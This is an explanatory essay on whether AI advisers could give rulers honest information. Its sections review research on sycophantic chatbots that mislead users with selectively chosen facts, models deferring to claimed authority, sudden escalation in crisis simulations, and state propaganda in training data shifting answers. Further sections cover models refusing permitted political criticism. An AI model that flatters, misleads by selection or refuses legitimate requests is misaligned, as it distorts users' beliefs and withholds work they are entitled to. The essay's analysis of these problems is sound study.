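This can happen even when a person reasons correctly. Suppose his narrow guess allows 10 possible examples, the real, wider rule allows 100, and he starts out thinking the two equally likely. He believes the chatbot picks examples at random. An example that fits his guess would then be ten times as likely under the narrow rule, so seeing one raises his confidence in his guess to 91%, and a second raises it to 99%. Yet he has learned nothing, because the chatbot chose both examples to fit what he had said. A random example would fall outside his guess nine times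 in ten, which would refute it.

The experiment shows how much participants could have gained from evidence chosen without regard to their opinions. A ruler could apply this by asking for the yields of 20 collective farms chosen at random, instead of asking an adviser for examples of successful ones. Because every participant used a chatbot, the experiment can't show that the ordinary model made people do worse than they would have done alone.

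### A perfect reasoner can still be misled

The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 people who became confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots, though this count doesn't show how common the problem is. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated such conversations to test whether the same thing could happen to somebody who weighed evidence perfectly.

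In each round of the simulation, the user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, choosing each side with a probability equal to his confidence in it. The chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. The user updates his belief as if the chatbot had chosen the fact impartially, but a flattering chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion he just gave.

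The rules are simple enough to work through for a chatbot that flatters every time but never lies. When the user voices the false view, the chatbot can find a fact to support it unless both facts point to the truth, so he hears a misleading fact 64% of the time. When he voices the true view, he hears a misleading fact only if both are misleading, which happens 16% of the time. If $b$ is his confidence in the falsehood, the chance that the next fact misleads him is

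$$0.64\,b+0.16\,(1-b)=0.16+0.48\,b.$$

This passes one half when $b$ reaches about 71%. The facts he hears are equally true on either side of that point, but they tend to correct him below it and move him further from the truth above it. A user who starts undecided will be 77% sure of the falsehood after hearing three more misleading facts than accurate ones. Under these rules, about 15% of such users would eventually become 99% sure of it, compared with under 1% of those who had an impartial chatbot.

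Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of flattery. When the chatbot could invent facts and flattered every time, half of the users became nearly certain of something false. Warning users helped a lot. Warned users could usually recognise a chatbot that flattered constantly and stop trusting it, but one that flattered 10% to 50% of the time still misled them more often than an impartial one did. They were more vulnerable to true facts chosen to flatter them than to invented ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

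This result is about an imaginary reasoner whose only source of information is the chatbot. A real ruler can also learn from maps, foreign newspapers and lost battles, which should make the spiral harder to sustain. If those other sources are also slanted to please him, they may not help much.

### Why the results differ

The studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they compared flattering chatbots with different things. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with imagined quarrels, people read either a flattering response or one that told them they were wrong. Suppose people would rate themselves 4 out of 7 without any advice. If flattery raises this to 4.3 and criticism lowers it to 3.3, the two groups differ by one point, but 0.7 of that comes from the criticism.

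A later study suggests that this matters. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and Lee also worked on this study, so it was unlikely to be biased against their earlier finding. It does not overturn that finding, because it measured something slightly different from willingness to apologise.

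| Study | Flattering chatbot | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary model | No chat | Choices moved back from initial leanings |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Model told to build confidence | No chat | No clear effect |
| Rathje and colleagues | Ordinary model | Chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity |
| Rathje and colleagues | Model told to validate | Chat about pets | Attitudes 2.68 points more extreme |
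| Cheng and colleagues | Model about as affirming as commercial ones | Non-sycophantic model | People felt about one point more in the right |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Model told to affirm | Neutral model | No clear rise in blame |
| Batista and Griffiths | Ordinary model | Random examples | 5.9% found the rule, against 29.5% |

The strength of the instructions also matters. Ordinary models did little harm in the two studies that compared them with no advice on the subject. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their study to 54 other models, and all of them favoured the user's side. Their own ordinary chatbot was more sycophantic than about two-thirds of these, so it was not unusually frank.

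The studies also measured different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices, many with money at stake, while Cheng and Rathje measured how people felt about their own conduct or about politics. A person loses no money by enjoying being told he was right about gun control, but a wrong tax estimate costs him a bonus. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more damage when someone's identity or pride is involved, as they are in most of what a fanatical ruler cares about.

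A single conversation may also be too short to reveal a spiral. In Chandra and colleagues' model, an undecided user needs at least 12 misleading replies to become 99% sure of a falsehood. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot sent only four or five messages per task.

Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, some of whom talked to a chatbot about personal problems every other day. People's certainty did not build up over time, and those with the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than those with the neutral one. But by the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family, and they reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than the other groups did. The study isn't quite a test of spiralling, because the conversations covered different topics and the chatbot kept no memory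 of them. For a ruler, a gradual shift towards consulting the chatbot may matter more than any single flattering answer.

### Deference to rank and ideology

These experiments did not include heads of state, but other researchers have varied the expertise that users claim. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that when a user simply stated a wrong opinion, models agreed with it 64% of the time on average. It made almost no difference whether the user claimed to be a beginner or advanced in the subject. The gap was at most 4.4 percentage points for any model.

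Joswin and colleagues, who found strong deference to physicians, object that this test used levels of skill instead of recognised ranks. It also paired people with subjects at random, so a novice in statistics might offer an opinion on quantum computing. And the users described themselves, which a model may discount because anybody can claim to be a professor. If models do discount such claims, a ruler who tells the model who he is could get franker answers than an aide who writes that the president believes the harvest has doubled.

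*It's Not Always Sycophancy* reports that models generally gave way more often when the person challenging their answers to economics questions claimed to be an expert in the field. Models from Mistral and Qwen gave way more across the board, while for GPT-5.4 the claim mattered mainly when the model was already unsure of its answer. This is a problem for a ruler who wants to know whether an enemy will fight, because a model should be unsure about that.

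In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), all five models accepted a wrong claim considerably more often when more than one authority endorsed it. They also deferred more when the same claim, in the same words, came at the end of the question instead of the beginning. If a ruler pasted in the minutes of a unanimous cabinet meeting, a model would probably agree too, even if the ministers had agreed only out of fear.

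However, rank alone does not always produce deference. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, giving the weaker of two models high status and the stronger one low status did not make the stronger one more deferential. Each deferred to the other about 75% of the time.

There is less evidence on ideology. Penn State researchers found that models mirrored a user's political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. A model could recognise a ruler's views from his published speeches, so he would hardly need to state them. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT that repeated its main analysis on Grok, documents chatbots adopting the user's framing of political questions. Framing can matter even when a model gives no opinion, because an adviser that accepts the word "traitors" for protesters has already conceded much of the argument about what to do with them.

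### Advice to a superior and in simulated crises

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) tested whether a model would support a superior who wanted to put more money into a failing investment. The model advised a company vice-president on 2,000 investment decisions. When earlier results had been bad and he proposed to commit more money anyway, the model supported him in none of 500 cases. After good results, it supported committing more money in only 5.6% of cases.

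The model was more likely to favour committing the money when the vice-president proposed the sensible alternative. The totals imply that it did so about 86% of the time after good results. It may therefore have seemed independent because it was contradicting him instead of judging the investment, and a ruler could learn little from such an adviser.

In most crisis simulations, models run countries rather than advise rulers. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early example, in which eight simulated nations spent 14 days choosing among 27 actions, from negotiation to starting a war. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) describes a later simulation by Payne with more advanced models. Under pressure, they sometimes reduced their violence but never made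 concessions or withdrew.

These results are worrying, and they suggest that a model could give a ruler aggressive advice even if his opinions had no effect on it. They are not evidence of flattery, because the models had nobody to flatter. However, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also cites work by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording a crisis or rerunning the same prompt changed a model's decisions, so a ruler who disliked one answer could ask again until he got another.

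How someone describes a crisis has a large effect on how AI models respond. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models on a dispute over Greenland. When the scenario emphasised coercion, escalating actions rose from 10.7% to 28.6%, with an increase in every model. This need not be sycophancy, since threats can be a good reason to respond more firmly. But a ruler who believes that hostile powers surround his country will describe every crisis as coercion, and a model could then repeat his view to him as if it were independent judgement.

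One model playing the United States chose highly coercive actions and justified them in legal language. It told few detectable lies, so a check for false statements would have missed most of what was wrong with its conduct.

Models also give different advice to different countries. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that they generally recommended uncooperative policies to Russia, China and India more often than to the United States and Britain. The models may have been imitating each government's expected behaviour, which would be a subtle form of telling a ruler what he wants to hear. But when given three options, they were generally less likely to recommend intervention to Russia and China, so their advice to autocracies was not always more hawkish.

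### Volunteers and rulers

Conlon and Schwardmann's volunteers had formed their leanings only minutes earlier, after reading about an unfamiliar task. They had no doctrine to defend and little to lose by changing their minds. Rathje's political topics are closer to a ruler's convictions, and even the chatbot that challenged people's views on them shifted those views by only about two points. People also considered that chatbot highly biased and the flattering one unbiased. A fanatic would probably be harder to persuade and more likely to see an honest adviser as an enemy.

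The volunteers had no power to punish anyone either, whereas a ruler does. This difference matters little for a chatbot, which has nothing to lose, but it matters a good deal for the people around the ruler who choose the chatbot's instructions and write down its answers.

Participants could not retrain the chatbot either, so their preferences had no lasting effect on the advice. Preferences varied with the setting. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots on their personal problems, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one over the neutral and challenging ones, mostly because they felt it understood them best and found it easiest to talk to. People may want frank advice about a tax bill but comfort about a quarrel. A ruler who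 sees a war as a matter of personal honour could easily want comfort about that too.

Finally, the volunteers had no staff competing to please them. They read the tasks themselves and described them accurately to the chatbot. A ruler usually has to rely on what his army tells him about itself, and any AI he consults has to rely on the same reports.

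## Whether AI can get round a ruler's officials

A ruler could also give an AI system information that his officials haven't handled. Satellites photograph fields and building sites, banks and phone companies record payments, and people complain online. Reading all of this used to require many clerks, who had their own superiors to please. An AI system could read it daily, compare every province with its neighbours, and report only to the ruler.

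The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI might turn dictatorships' desire to concentrate information and power in one place from a handicap in the twentieth century into a "decisive advantage" in the twenty-first. He meant this as a warning, though a ruler who suspects his officials of lying would welcome it. The political scientist Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, quotes the prediction as one that neatly combines common mistakes.

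### A county that triples its harvest

Suppose a county usually grows 4 tonnes of grain per hectare on 10,000 hectares, and this year it reports 12 tonnes per hectare. A model could check this against other records, without satellite images. Neighbouring counties with the same soil and rain report between 4 and 5. The extra 80,000 tonnes would fill 4,000 twenty-tonne lorries, which should show up in road tolls and fuel sales, and farmers who had tripled their income would be buying more. If none of this happened, the claim is almost certainly false, even if the true harvest is unknown. Statisticians can make the same checks, and Mao's government knew in 1958 that its provinces exaggerated. But a county secretary can end a statistician's career, whereas a model doesn't face that risk and can check every county every week.

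Small lies are harder to catch. Suppose an estimate from satellite images is typically wrong by 10% for a single county. The county that claims 12 tonnes instead of 4 is out by twenty times that, but a county that reports 4.4 tonnes is out by no more than the usual error, so nobody could fairly accuse it. If all 2,000 counties in the country add 10%, however, the ruler can detect the exaggeration in the national total. Independent errors mostly cancel, so the typical error of an average over 2,000 similar counties is only $10\%/\sqrt{2000}$, or about 0.2%. The ruler would know the size of the harvest quite precisely but could not show that any particular county had lied.

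Using a model to check harvest reports against images of fields stops working if the errors have a common cause. The model learns how many tonnes a green field represents, usually from old images matched with old harvest figures. If every county padded those figures by 25%, the model learns that a field yielding 4 tonnes yields 5. Its national estimate is then 25% too high and matches the inflated official statistics. The model still flags the county that claims 12 tonnes, but it also flags the only honest county, which reports 4 where the model estimates 5 and so seems to be hiding a fifth of its crop.

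Martinez avoided this problem in his study of night-time lights because he could compare autocracies with democracies. A ruler would need a similar comparison, such as figures from farms abroad, or from a few hundred plots where people he trusts cut and weigh the grain.

Images of a field also don't show what happens after the harvest. The model could establish that the county grew 40,000 tonnes and still miss that officials then took 30,000. The images wouldn't show who had inflated the figure either.

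### Reports from frightened people

Much of what a ruler wants to know comes from people, who can be afraid of him. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell and colleagues describe machine learning as a loop in which a program makes a guess, compares it with the result and adjusts. This works for YouTube because the results come from viewers actually watching or leaving. In an autocracy, the results often come from people who have reason to pretend.

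They also expect the ruler's ideology to shape what his engineers tell the system to look for. If the police train a program on arrest records to find likely dissidents, it will point them towards the groups they already arrest most, and the new arrests will seem to confirm its predictions. Democracies have this problem too, but people there can protest about it. In an autocracy, the officials who could correct the program share the prejudices built into it, so they don't notice the bias.

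Their best example is the internet-based system that China built after the SARS epidemic of 2003 to report disease quickly to Beijing. The system worked well technically, but when a new infection appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, nobody dared to use it. Local officials punished a doctor who had reported the infection and kept announcing "no new cases" until their political meetings were over.

Farrell later admitted that nobody should have staked their life on the essay's thesis, because its bold statements were claims about what was plausible. Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, provided better evidence. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang argues that people under repression change what they write, which leaves less useful information in AI training data. He concludes that the more a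 regime represses, the worse its AI should perform.

According to Farrell, Yang began with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. He had somehow obtained a program that a Chinese social media company uses to score posts for political sensitivity, so he could imitate a working censor. His simulations showed that self-censorship badly damages a system that learns from such posts, and that adding many more of them hardly helps. Giving the system Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where the writers had less to fear, made it significantly more accurate.

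Even 10 million posts can't show a ruler how many people are angry if he doesn't know how many are keeping quiet. Suppose 30% of a city's people are angry about food prices, everybody posts once, and only one angry person in 50 dares to mention the subject. Complaints then make up 0.6% of posts. Increasing the sample from 10,000 posts to 10 million reduces the margin of error on that figure from about 0.15 percentage points to 0.005, but the figure is still far below 30%. The ruler could multiply it by 50 if he knew how few angry people spoke up. If he guesses that one in ten does, he will estimate that 6% are angry. If complaints double the next month, he can't tell whether people have become angrier or less afraid.

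Yang tested whether a system could recognise posts that a censor would want to remove, which is a different task from telling a ruler what the public thinks. But the same text is missing for both tasks, so the result probably applies to both. Yang defends the argument again in a later conference paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

The Twitter result is more encouraging for a ruler than the rest. A large language model has usually been trained on a great deal of uncensored text before his engineers add anything, so it already contains some information about what angry people write when they aren't afraid. A reader of Farrell's article compared the regime's dependence on foreign data to the old joke that, after communism had conquered the world, the Soviets would keep Finland capitalist so that somebody knew what things cost. However, Chinese users have developed coded language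 to get past the censors, and posts on Twitter may not resemble it (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

### Gaming the machine

Officials adapt as well. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, apply Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Local officials have reason to suppress alerts if Beijing demands stability, and to inflate threats if it demands vigilance. The firms that sell surveillance software also exaggerate its reliability. Because computer output looks like hard data, a leader may trust a number more than he would trust the official who entered it.

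Officials sometimes game a measure by changing the facts themselves. Farrell and colleagues recount that during Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, officials moved people from their village homes into urban apartments to improve the statistics, and some of them later fell back into poverty. A satellite image would have shown the empty houses but would not have shown the poverty. In the grain county, officials who knew that the model estimated harvests from the greenness of the fields could plant a fast-growing fodder crop, which would raise the estimate while the grain harvest fell.

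Officials can also take control of the system. In 2022 depositors in Henan tried to travel to a protest about failed rural banks. China was using a phone app that showed each person's infection risk as a coloured code, and local officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red to stop them. On a national dashboard, the red codes would have looked like a small outbreak.

In their main argument, Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a program that searches for dissidents with 99% accuracy. If one person in 10,000 is a dissident, almost everyone the program flags is innocent. They think the search for hidden opponents will therefore fail however good the software becomes. But the same arithmetic helps a ruler who is checking officials, because lying officials may be very common. The table assumes that half of all counties exaggerate heavily.

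| The ruler is looking for | Searched | Real cases | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissidents | 1,000,000 people | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Counties that exaggerate heavily | 2,000 counties | 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 99% |

Even for finding dissidents, better software helps more than they acknowledge. At 99.99% accuracy, the program would raise about 100 false alarms in a million people, roughly as many as there are dissidents. Their stronger argument is that people change their behaviour once they know what the program looks for, which keeps it from becoming that accurate.

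Counties would change their behaviour too. After the first audit, none would claim triple its usual harvest, and most would learn to exaggerate only as much as the model's usual error could hide. A ruler whose counties all exaggerated by 10% would still be far better informed than Mao was in 1958.

A measure is hard to game when faking a good result takes nearly as much effort as achieving it. Officials once replanted rice along the route of Mao's train, but no county could do that for every field under a satellite's path. Keeping the measure secret or changing it each year would also help, at least until someone in the statistics office leaked it.

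### Censored text in the training data

An AI adviser's answers also reflect its training data. Developers usually start with a crawl, a huge collection of web pages copied by a program. They remove spam and duplicates and train the model on much of the rest. A government can affect this collection without contacting the developer. If its censors delete a critical article, the crawler can't copy it. State newspapers also publish a lot of text for free, while many independent publishers charge readers or block crawlers. As Yang observes in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, free speech in democracies improves a dictator's AI, and his censorship influences AI built there.

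In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this influence in six linked studies. They first compared 189 million Chinese-language documents from an open training collection with articles that the Communist Party had scripted or distributed through a study app. About 3.1 million of the documents (1.64%) shared long passages with those articles, 41 times the number of documents that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the proportion ranged from 3% to 24%.

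Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of the text. A separate count in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It found that pages from state media's own websites made up just 0.2% of the Chinese pages in another large collection, which is almost exactly 12% of 1.64%.

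To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model originally trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on 64,000 scripted articles changed its description of China from an autocracy to a democracy. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, so the scripted wording itself seems to matter.

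Researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 and judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose that answer no more often than chance. Larger models showed a bigger difference than smaller ones from the same company, so a more capable adviser is not necessarily more independent. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended to favour the government more in the local language where the press was less free.

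The commercial results can't prove that state media caused the difference, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text their models were trained on. Chinese text might be more favorable to China for other reasons. But the Llama experiment shows that training on state media can produce such a difference, and the researchers report replicating three of the studies with newer models.

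A ruler normally asks questions in his own language, so he would get the answer closest to what his own newspapers print. He could reduce the problem by also asking in English and comparing the answers. English text contains state propaganda too, though state media supplies only a small share of English pages. Li and colleagues found that editorially controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025, but much of the recent jump happened because independent public broadcasters blocked the crawlers. State media as a whole shrank from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages, so the controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. The problem is more serious in small languages, with state media accounting for 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 8.3% of Turkmen ones.

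### Models that refuse

Some models also decline to criticise repressive governments. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for material critical of governments and leaders. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that they refused 14% of requests about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones. Suzor's *An Export We Don’t Want* lists the restrictive countries as Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. According to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against China's leader or Thailand's king. The sample is small, with five countries in each group, and the test can't show whether the refusals come from training data or from deliberate caution.

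The reason models built in China refuse more is easier to identify. China Media Project explains that developers must file any model with the national internet regulator, and meet its standards, before they can legally launch it in China. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests, changing only the country. Chinese-developed models refused much more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. Requests to help organise people were refused more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

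Earlier researchers likewise found that Chinese censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but were strictest about posts that might lead to street protests. Complaints are useful to the leadership, but a company gains nothing by letting them through, and the regulator may punish it if it does. Liu and colleagues accordingly found that the models also refused some criticism that could not have led to protests. A state that hands censorship to software firms may therefore lose complaints its leaders would have wanted to read.

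Still, a ruler who asks what people in Henan are complaining about is making a different request from a citizen who asks for a leaflet, and he can order his engineers to remove the model's refusals. Removing what a model absorbed from propaganda is much harder, and he may not know it is there.

### Who chooses the documents

Even if a ruler has a frank model, sound training data and working satellites, somebody still decides what the model reads before it answers. Niu, whose comparison with the Qin court was about flattery, makes a second and stronger argument about this, using two later dynasties.

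After a great rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors found the civil service too slow at sending military orders, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to speed up some reports and delay others. They seldom had to forge anything, because a report of famine that arrived after the emperor had approved a campaign could not affect his decision. This filtering eventually made the eunuchs more powerful than the chancellor.

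Many AI systems have a similar bottleneck, called retrieval. A program turns the question and every document in the files into lists of numbers, $q$ and $d$, and calculates how closely they point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}.$$

The AI adviser receives only the documents that score highest for similarity to the ruler's question. In a simplified system, two numbers represent each text, the first for how much it concerns record harvests and the second for how much it concerns hunger. A ministry bulletin might be (0.9, 0.1) and a villager's letter (0.3, 0.9). If the ruler asks about the record harvest, (1, 0), the bulletin scores 0.99 and the letter 0.32. If he asks whether anyone is hungry, (0, 1), the bulletin scores 0.11 and the letter 0.95. Real systems use hundreds of numbers or more, and no single number has such a clear meaning,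 but the wording of the question affects the results in the same way. A ruler who asks only about his triumphs will get files about triumphs, even if nobody has tampered with the files.

An official who can adjust the ranking has more power. Suppose 400 of 1,000 honest reports mention shortages and the adviser reads ten. If the program drew the ten at random, the chance that none mentioned shortages would be 0.6%. By adjusting the ranking, a minister could keep shortages out of the ten every time without deleting or falsifying any reports. Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that the choice of documents matters in practice. When they gave models one country's state media on a territorial dispute, the models' answers moved towards that country's claim. The effect was strongest with articles written in English for foreigners.

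Niu's other case begins in 1380, when the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to keep power for himself and then could not get through the paperwork. Secretaries began attaching a draft reply to each document. The emperor could reject a draft, but then he had to work out a better reply himself, so he came to approve the drafts routinely. Niu expects rulers to approve AI summaries and drafts in the same way, because checking a fluent page against the original files takes nearly as long as writing it.

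AI will probably reduce the retrieval problem. The eunuchs were powerful because no emperor could read everything, whereas a model can read all 1,000 reports if somebody pays for the computing. But the ruler will still read one page about them, and whoever writes the model's standing instructions can influence that page with a single sentence, such as "Treat ministry figures as final." Putkaradze notes that a ruler's closest advisers can sabotage any other source he tries to use. An AI system gives them many opportunities to do so because it needs engineers, contracts and access to files. A cautious ruler could compare answers from separate systems built by two rival teams, much as Saddam had rival services watch for plots.

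Niu also compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after adjusting for the growth of their AI industries. He suggests that smoothly run administrations handle failures internally, so the public never hears of them.

The pattern has other explanations. Suppose one country has 100 failures and the public learns of 40. A second country with 20 on record may have had 100 failures and hidden more of them, or it may have had only 50 and been just as open, perhaps because its government was more competent. Niu calls the test a plausibility probe and does not claim that it measures safety. The test provides even less evidence about what rulers know, because a president may learn of a failure that newspapers never report. The data would bear on his main argument only if they recorded what leaders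 knew, and no public database does.

### Facts with a physical trace

AI could help a ruler most with facts that leave evidence his officials neither produce nor measure, such as the size of a harvest, the progress of a dam, the number of ships in a port or the traffic on a road. He would need some honest measurements to calibrate the model, and small lies would still go undetected.

Records that people create while doing something else are less reliable but still useful. Payments show what families buy, although people who know the state is watching may switch to cash. An army's condition is harder to judge from outside. Satellite images can show how many tanks are in a depot, but the unit that owns them records whether they run and whether the crews have trained. A model using those records would be relying on what the commanders had chosen to write, so Saddam would have learned little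 more from it about his Republican Guard.

Opinions and intentions leave the weakest evidence. More computing power will not show how many silent citizens are loyal. By June 1941, Soviet intelligence had already counted Hitler's divisions, but Stalin still had difficulty knowing what Hitler meant to do with them.

Hunger lies somewhere in between, and AI might save a great many lives there. Officials like those who hid the famine in Xinyang from Mao would find that much harder today, because phone use would drop across the whole prefecture, markets would empty, and new graves would appear in satellite images. A ruler with his own access to such data could learn within weeks that something terrible was happening, though he might have to send someone to find out what.

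## Whether an ideological ruler would want the truth, and what he would do with it

A ruler who learned of a famine within weeks could still dismiss the report, as Stalin dismissed warnings of a German invasion in June 1941, or believe it and carry on anyway. Good data is therefore not enough to support the argument that AI would end the flattery.

1. The ruler can obtain a model that answers candidly.
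2. He keeps it candid after it has displeased him.
3. He believes it when it contradicts him.
4. He then changes course in a way that makes him less dangerous.

If each step had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have only about a 24% chance of holding. The 70% is invented, and the real chances differ a lot between steps. Getting a fairly candid model is easy, but making a fanatic less dangerous by telling him the truth is much harder.

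### Obtaining a candid model

The ruler could subscribe to the best foreign model, but its developer has rules about what the model will help with, may store his questions, and can end the service. His most important questions are also his most secret. If he asks an American chatbot whether his army could hold the capital for a month, the company that runs it may learn that he has doubts about his army.

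Vladimir Putin has already objected to relying on foreign AI models. In November 2025, according to the Russian state news agency TASS, he told a conference that Russia could not allow "critical dependence on foreign systems" and called the matter one of "value-based sovereignty". *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) reports his explanation that language models can influence the views of whole nations. *Sovereign Intelligence*, published by Ukraine Crisis Media Center, an advocacy group hostile to Russia, describes legislation that would let the government list sensitive systems, including state databases, where only "sovereign" models may run. Putin's stated concern was public opinion, but such a rule would probably also limit what his own staff can consult.

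An open-weight model avoids most of these problems. Its developer publishes the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough computers can run it in private and retrain it. The developer can't see the questions or switch the model off.

The most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The gap on Epoch's index of general capability averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly above the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

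The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months. Even an eight-month lag would matter little to a ruler who wanted to know whether a county could have tripled its harvest, though it would matter more if he were trying to break into a rival's networks.

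A capable model isn't necessarily candid, and every model that Conlon and Schwardmann checked favoured the user's side. But their ordinary chatbot still drew people back from their initial leanings, so a ruler could get worse advice than an unmodified open model would give.

### What leaders have done so far

Most documented cases of leaders consulting chatbots come from democracies, where journalists can ask about it. Min (2025), in *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, reports that Ulf Kristersson often used ChatGPT and the French service LeChat for a second opinion. He said he asked what others had done, and "should we think the complete opposite?" Critics replied that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. But asking for the opposite view is a good habit, since a leader has probably heard fewer of the arguments against his own side.

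South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, used a chatbot's answer to support a position he had already taken. The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) reports that he published a response from Google's Gemini during a dispute over whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend cabinet meetings. An opposition lawmaker, Na Kyung-won, accused him of wording the question to get the answer he wanted. Lee's office said he had only checked legal facts. If Na was right, Lee used Gemini somewhat as Hitler used Göring's promise, as an authority to cite against people who disagreed with him.

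Donald Trump is an elected president whom courts and Congress can check, so he is not an autocrat in the sense used here, but he reportedly consulted a chatbot about using force. The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked* relays an unnamed official's account in *Time* that Trump met Elon Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025 and spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company. He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, and Grok predicted that many would welcome it. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January, and some Venezuelans did celebrate. Trump reportedly came away thinking that Grok was ingenious.

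The evidence does not fully support the headline. Știrile ProTV's *Dezvăluire Time* points out that the published account does not show Grok recommending the capture, and nobody has shown that its answer changed Trump's mind. In September 2026, Trump confirmed that he used AI but declined to say for what, according to The New Republic's *Trump Refuses to Say What Exactly He's Using AI For*.

One correct forecast is weak evidence of a good adviser. If a leader thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be right 80% of the time or only half the time, one success should raise his estimate that it is the better forecaster from 50% to about 62%. The forecast about celebrations also didn't cover what would happen next. According to the Daily Beast, Venezuelans were still waiting for free elections nine months later.

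The closest case to an autocrat taking AI advice comes from the United Arab Emirates, where voters cannot remove the hereditary rulers. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026 (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). In September 2026 the cabinet approved a system of 32 specialised AI advisers that assess policies and recommend decisions.

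According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the recommendations come from "an approved set of inputs and sources". Restricting the sources may keep out rumours and forgeries, but it also gives whoever approves them much of the power Niu attributes to the Tang eunuchs, who decided which reports the emperor saw in time. The announcement gives no example of a recommendation that ministers disliked, so we can't tell from it whether the system is candid.

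### Keeping it candid

At the end of September 2026, the American government launched a chatbot on its website America.gov. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Trump's New America.gov AI Chatbot Say About His Claims* reports on CNN tests in which the chatbot repeatedly contradicted President Trump. It answered that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and that grocery prices had risen since January 2025. Trump had claimed more than $21 trillion in new investment, but the chatbot replied that the officially measured amounts were much smaller.

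A government can build a model whose answers contradict its own leader, at least for the first few days after launch. The White House replied that the site would "continue to be updated", which does not make clear what would change. The chatbot also depended on honest federal statistics and court-tested election results, which an autocrat's officials might not supply.

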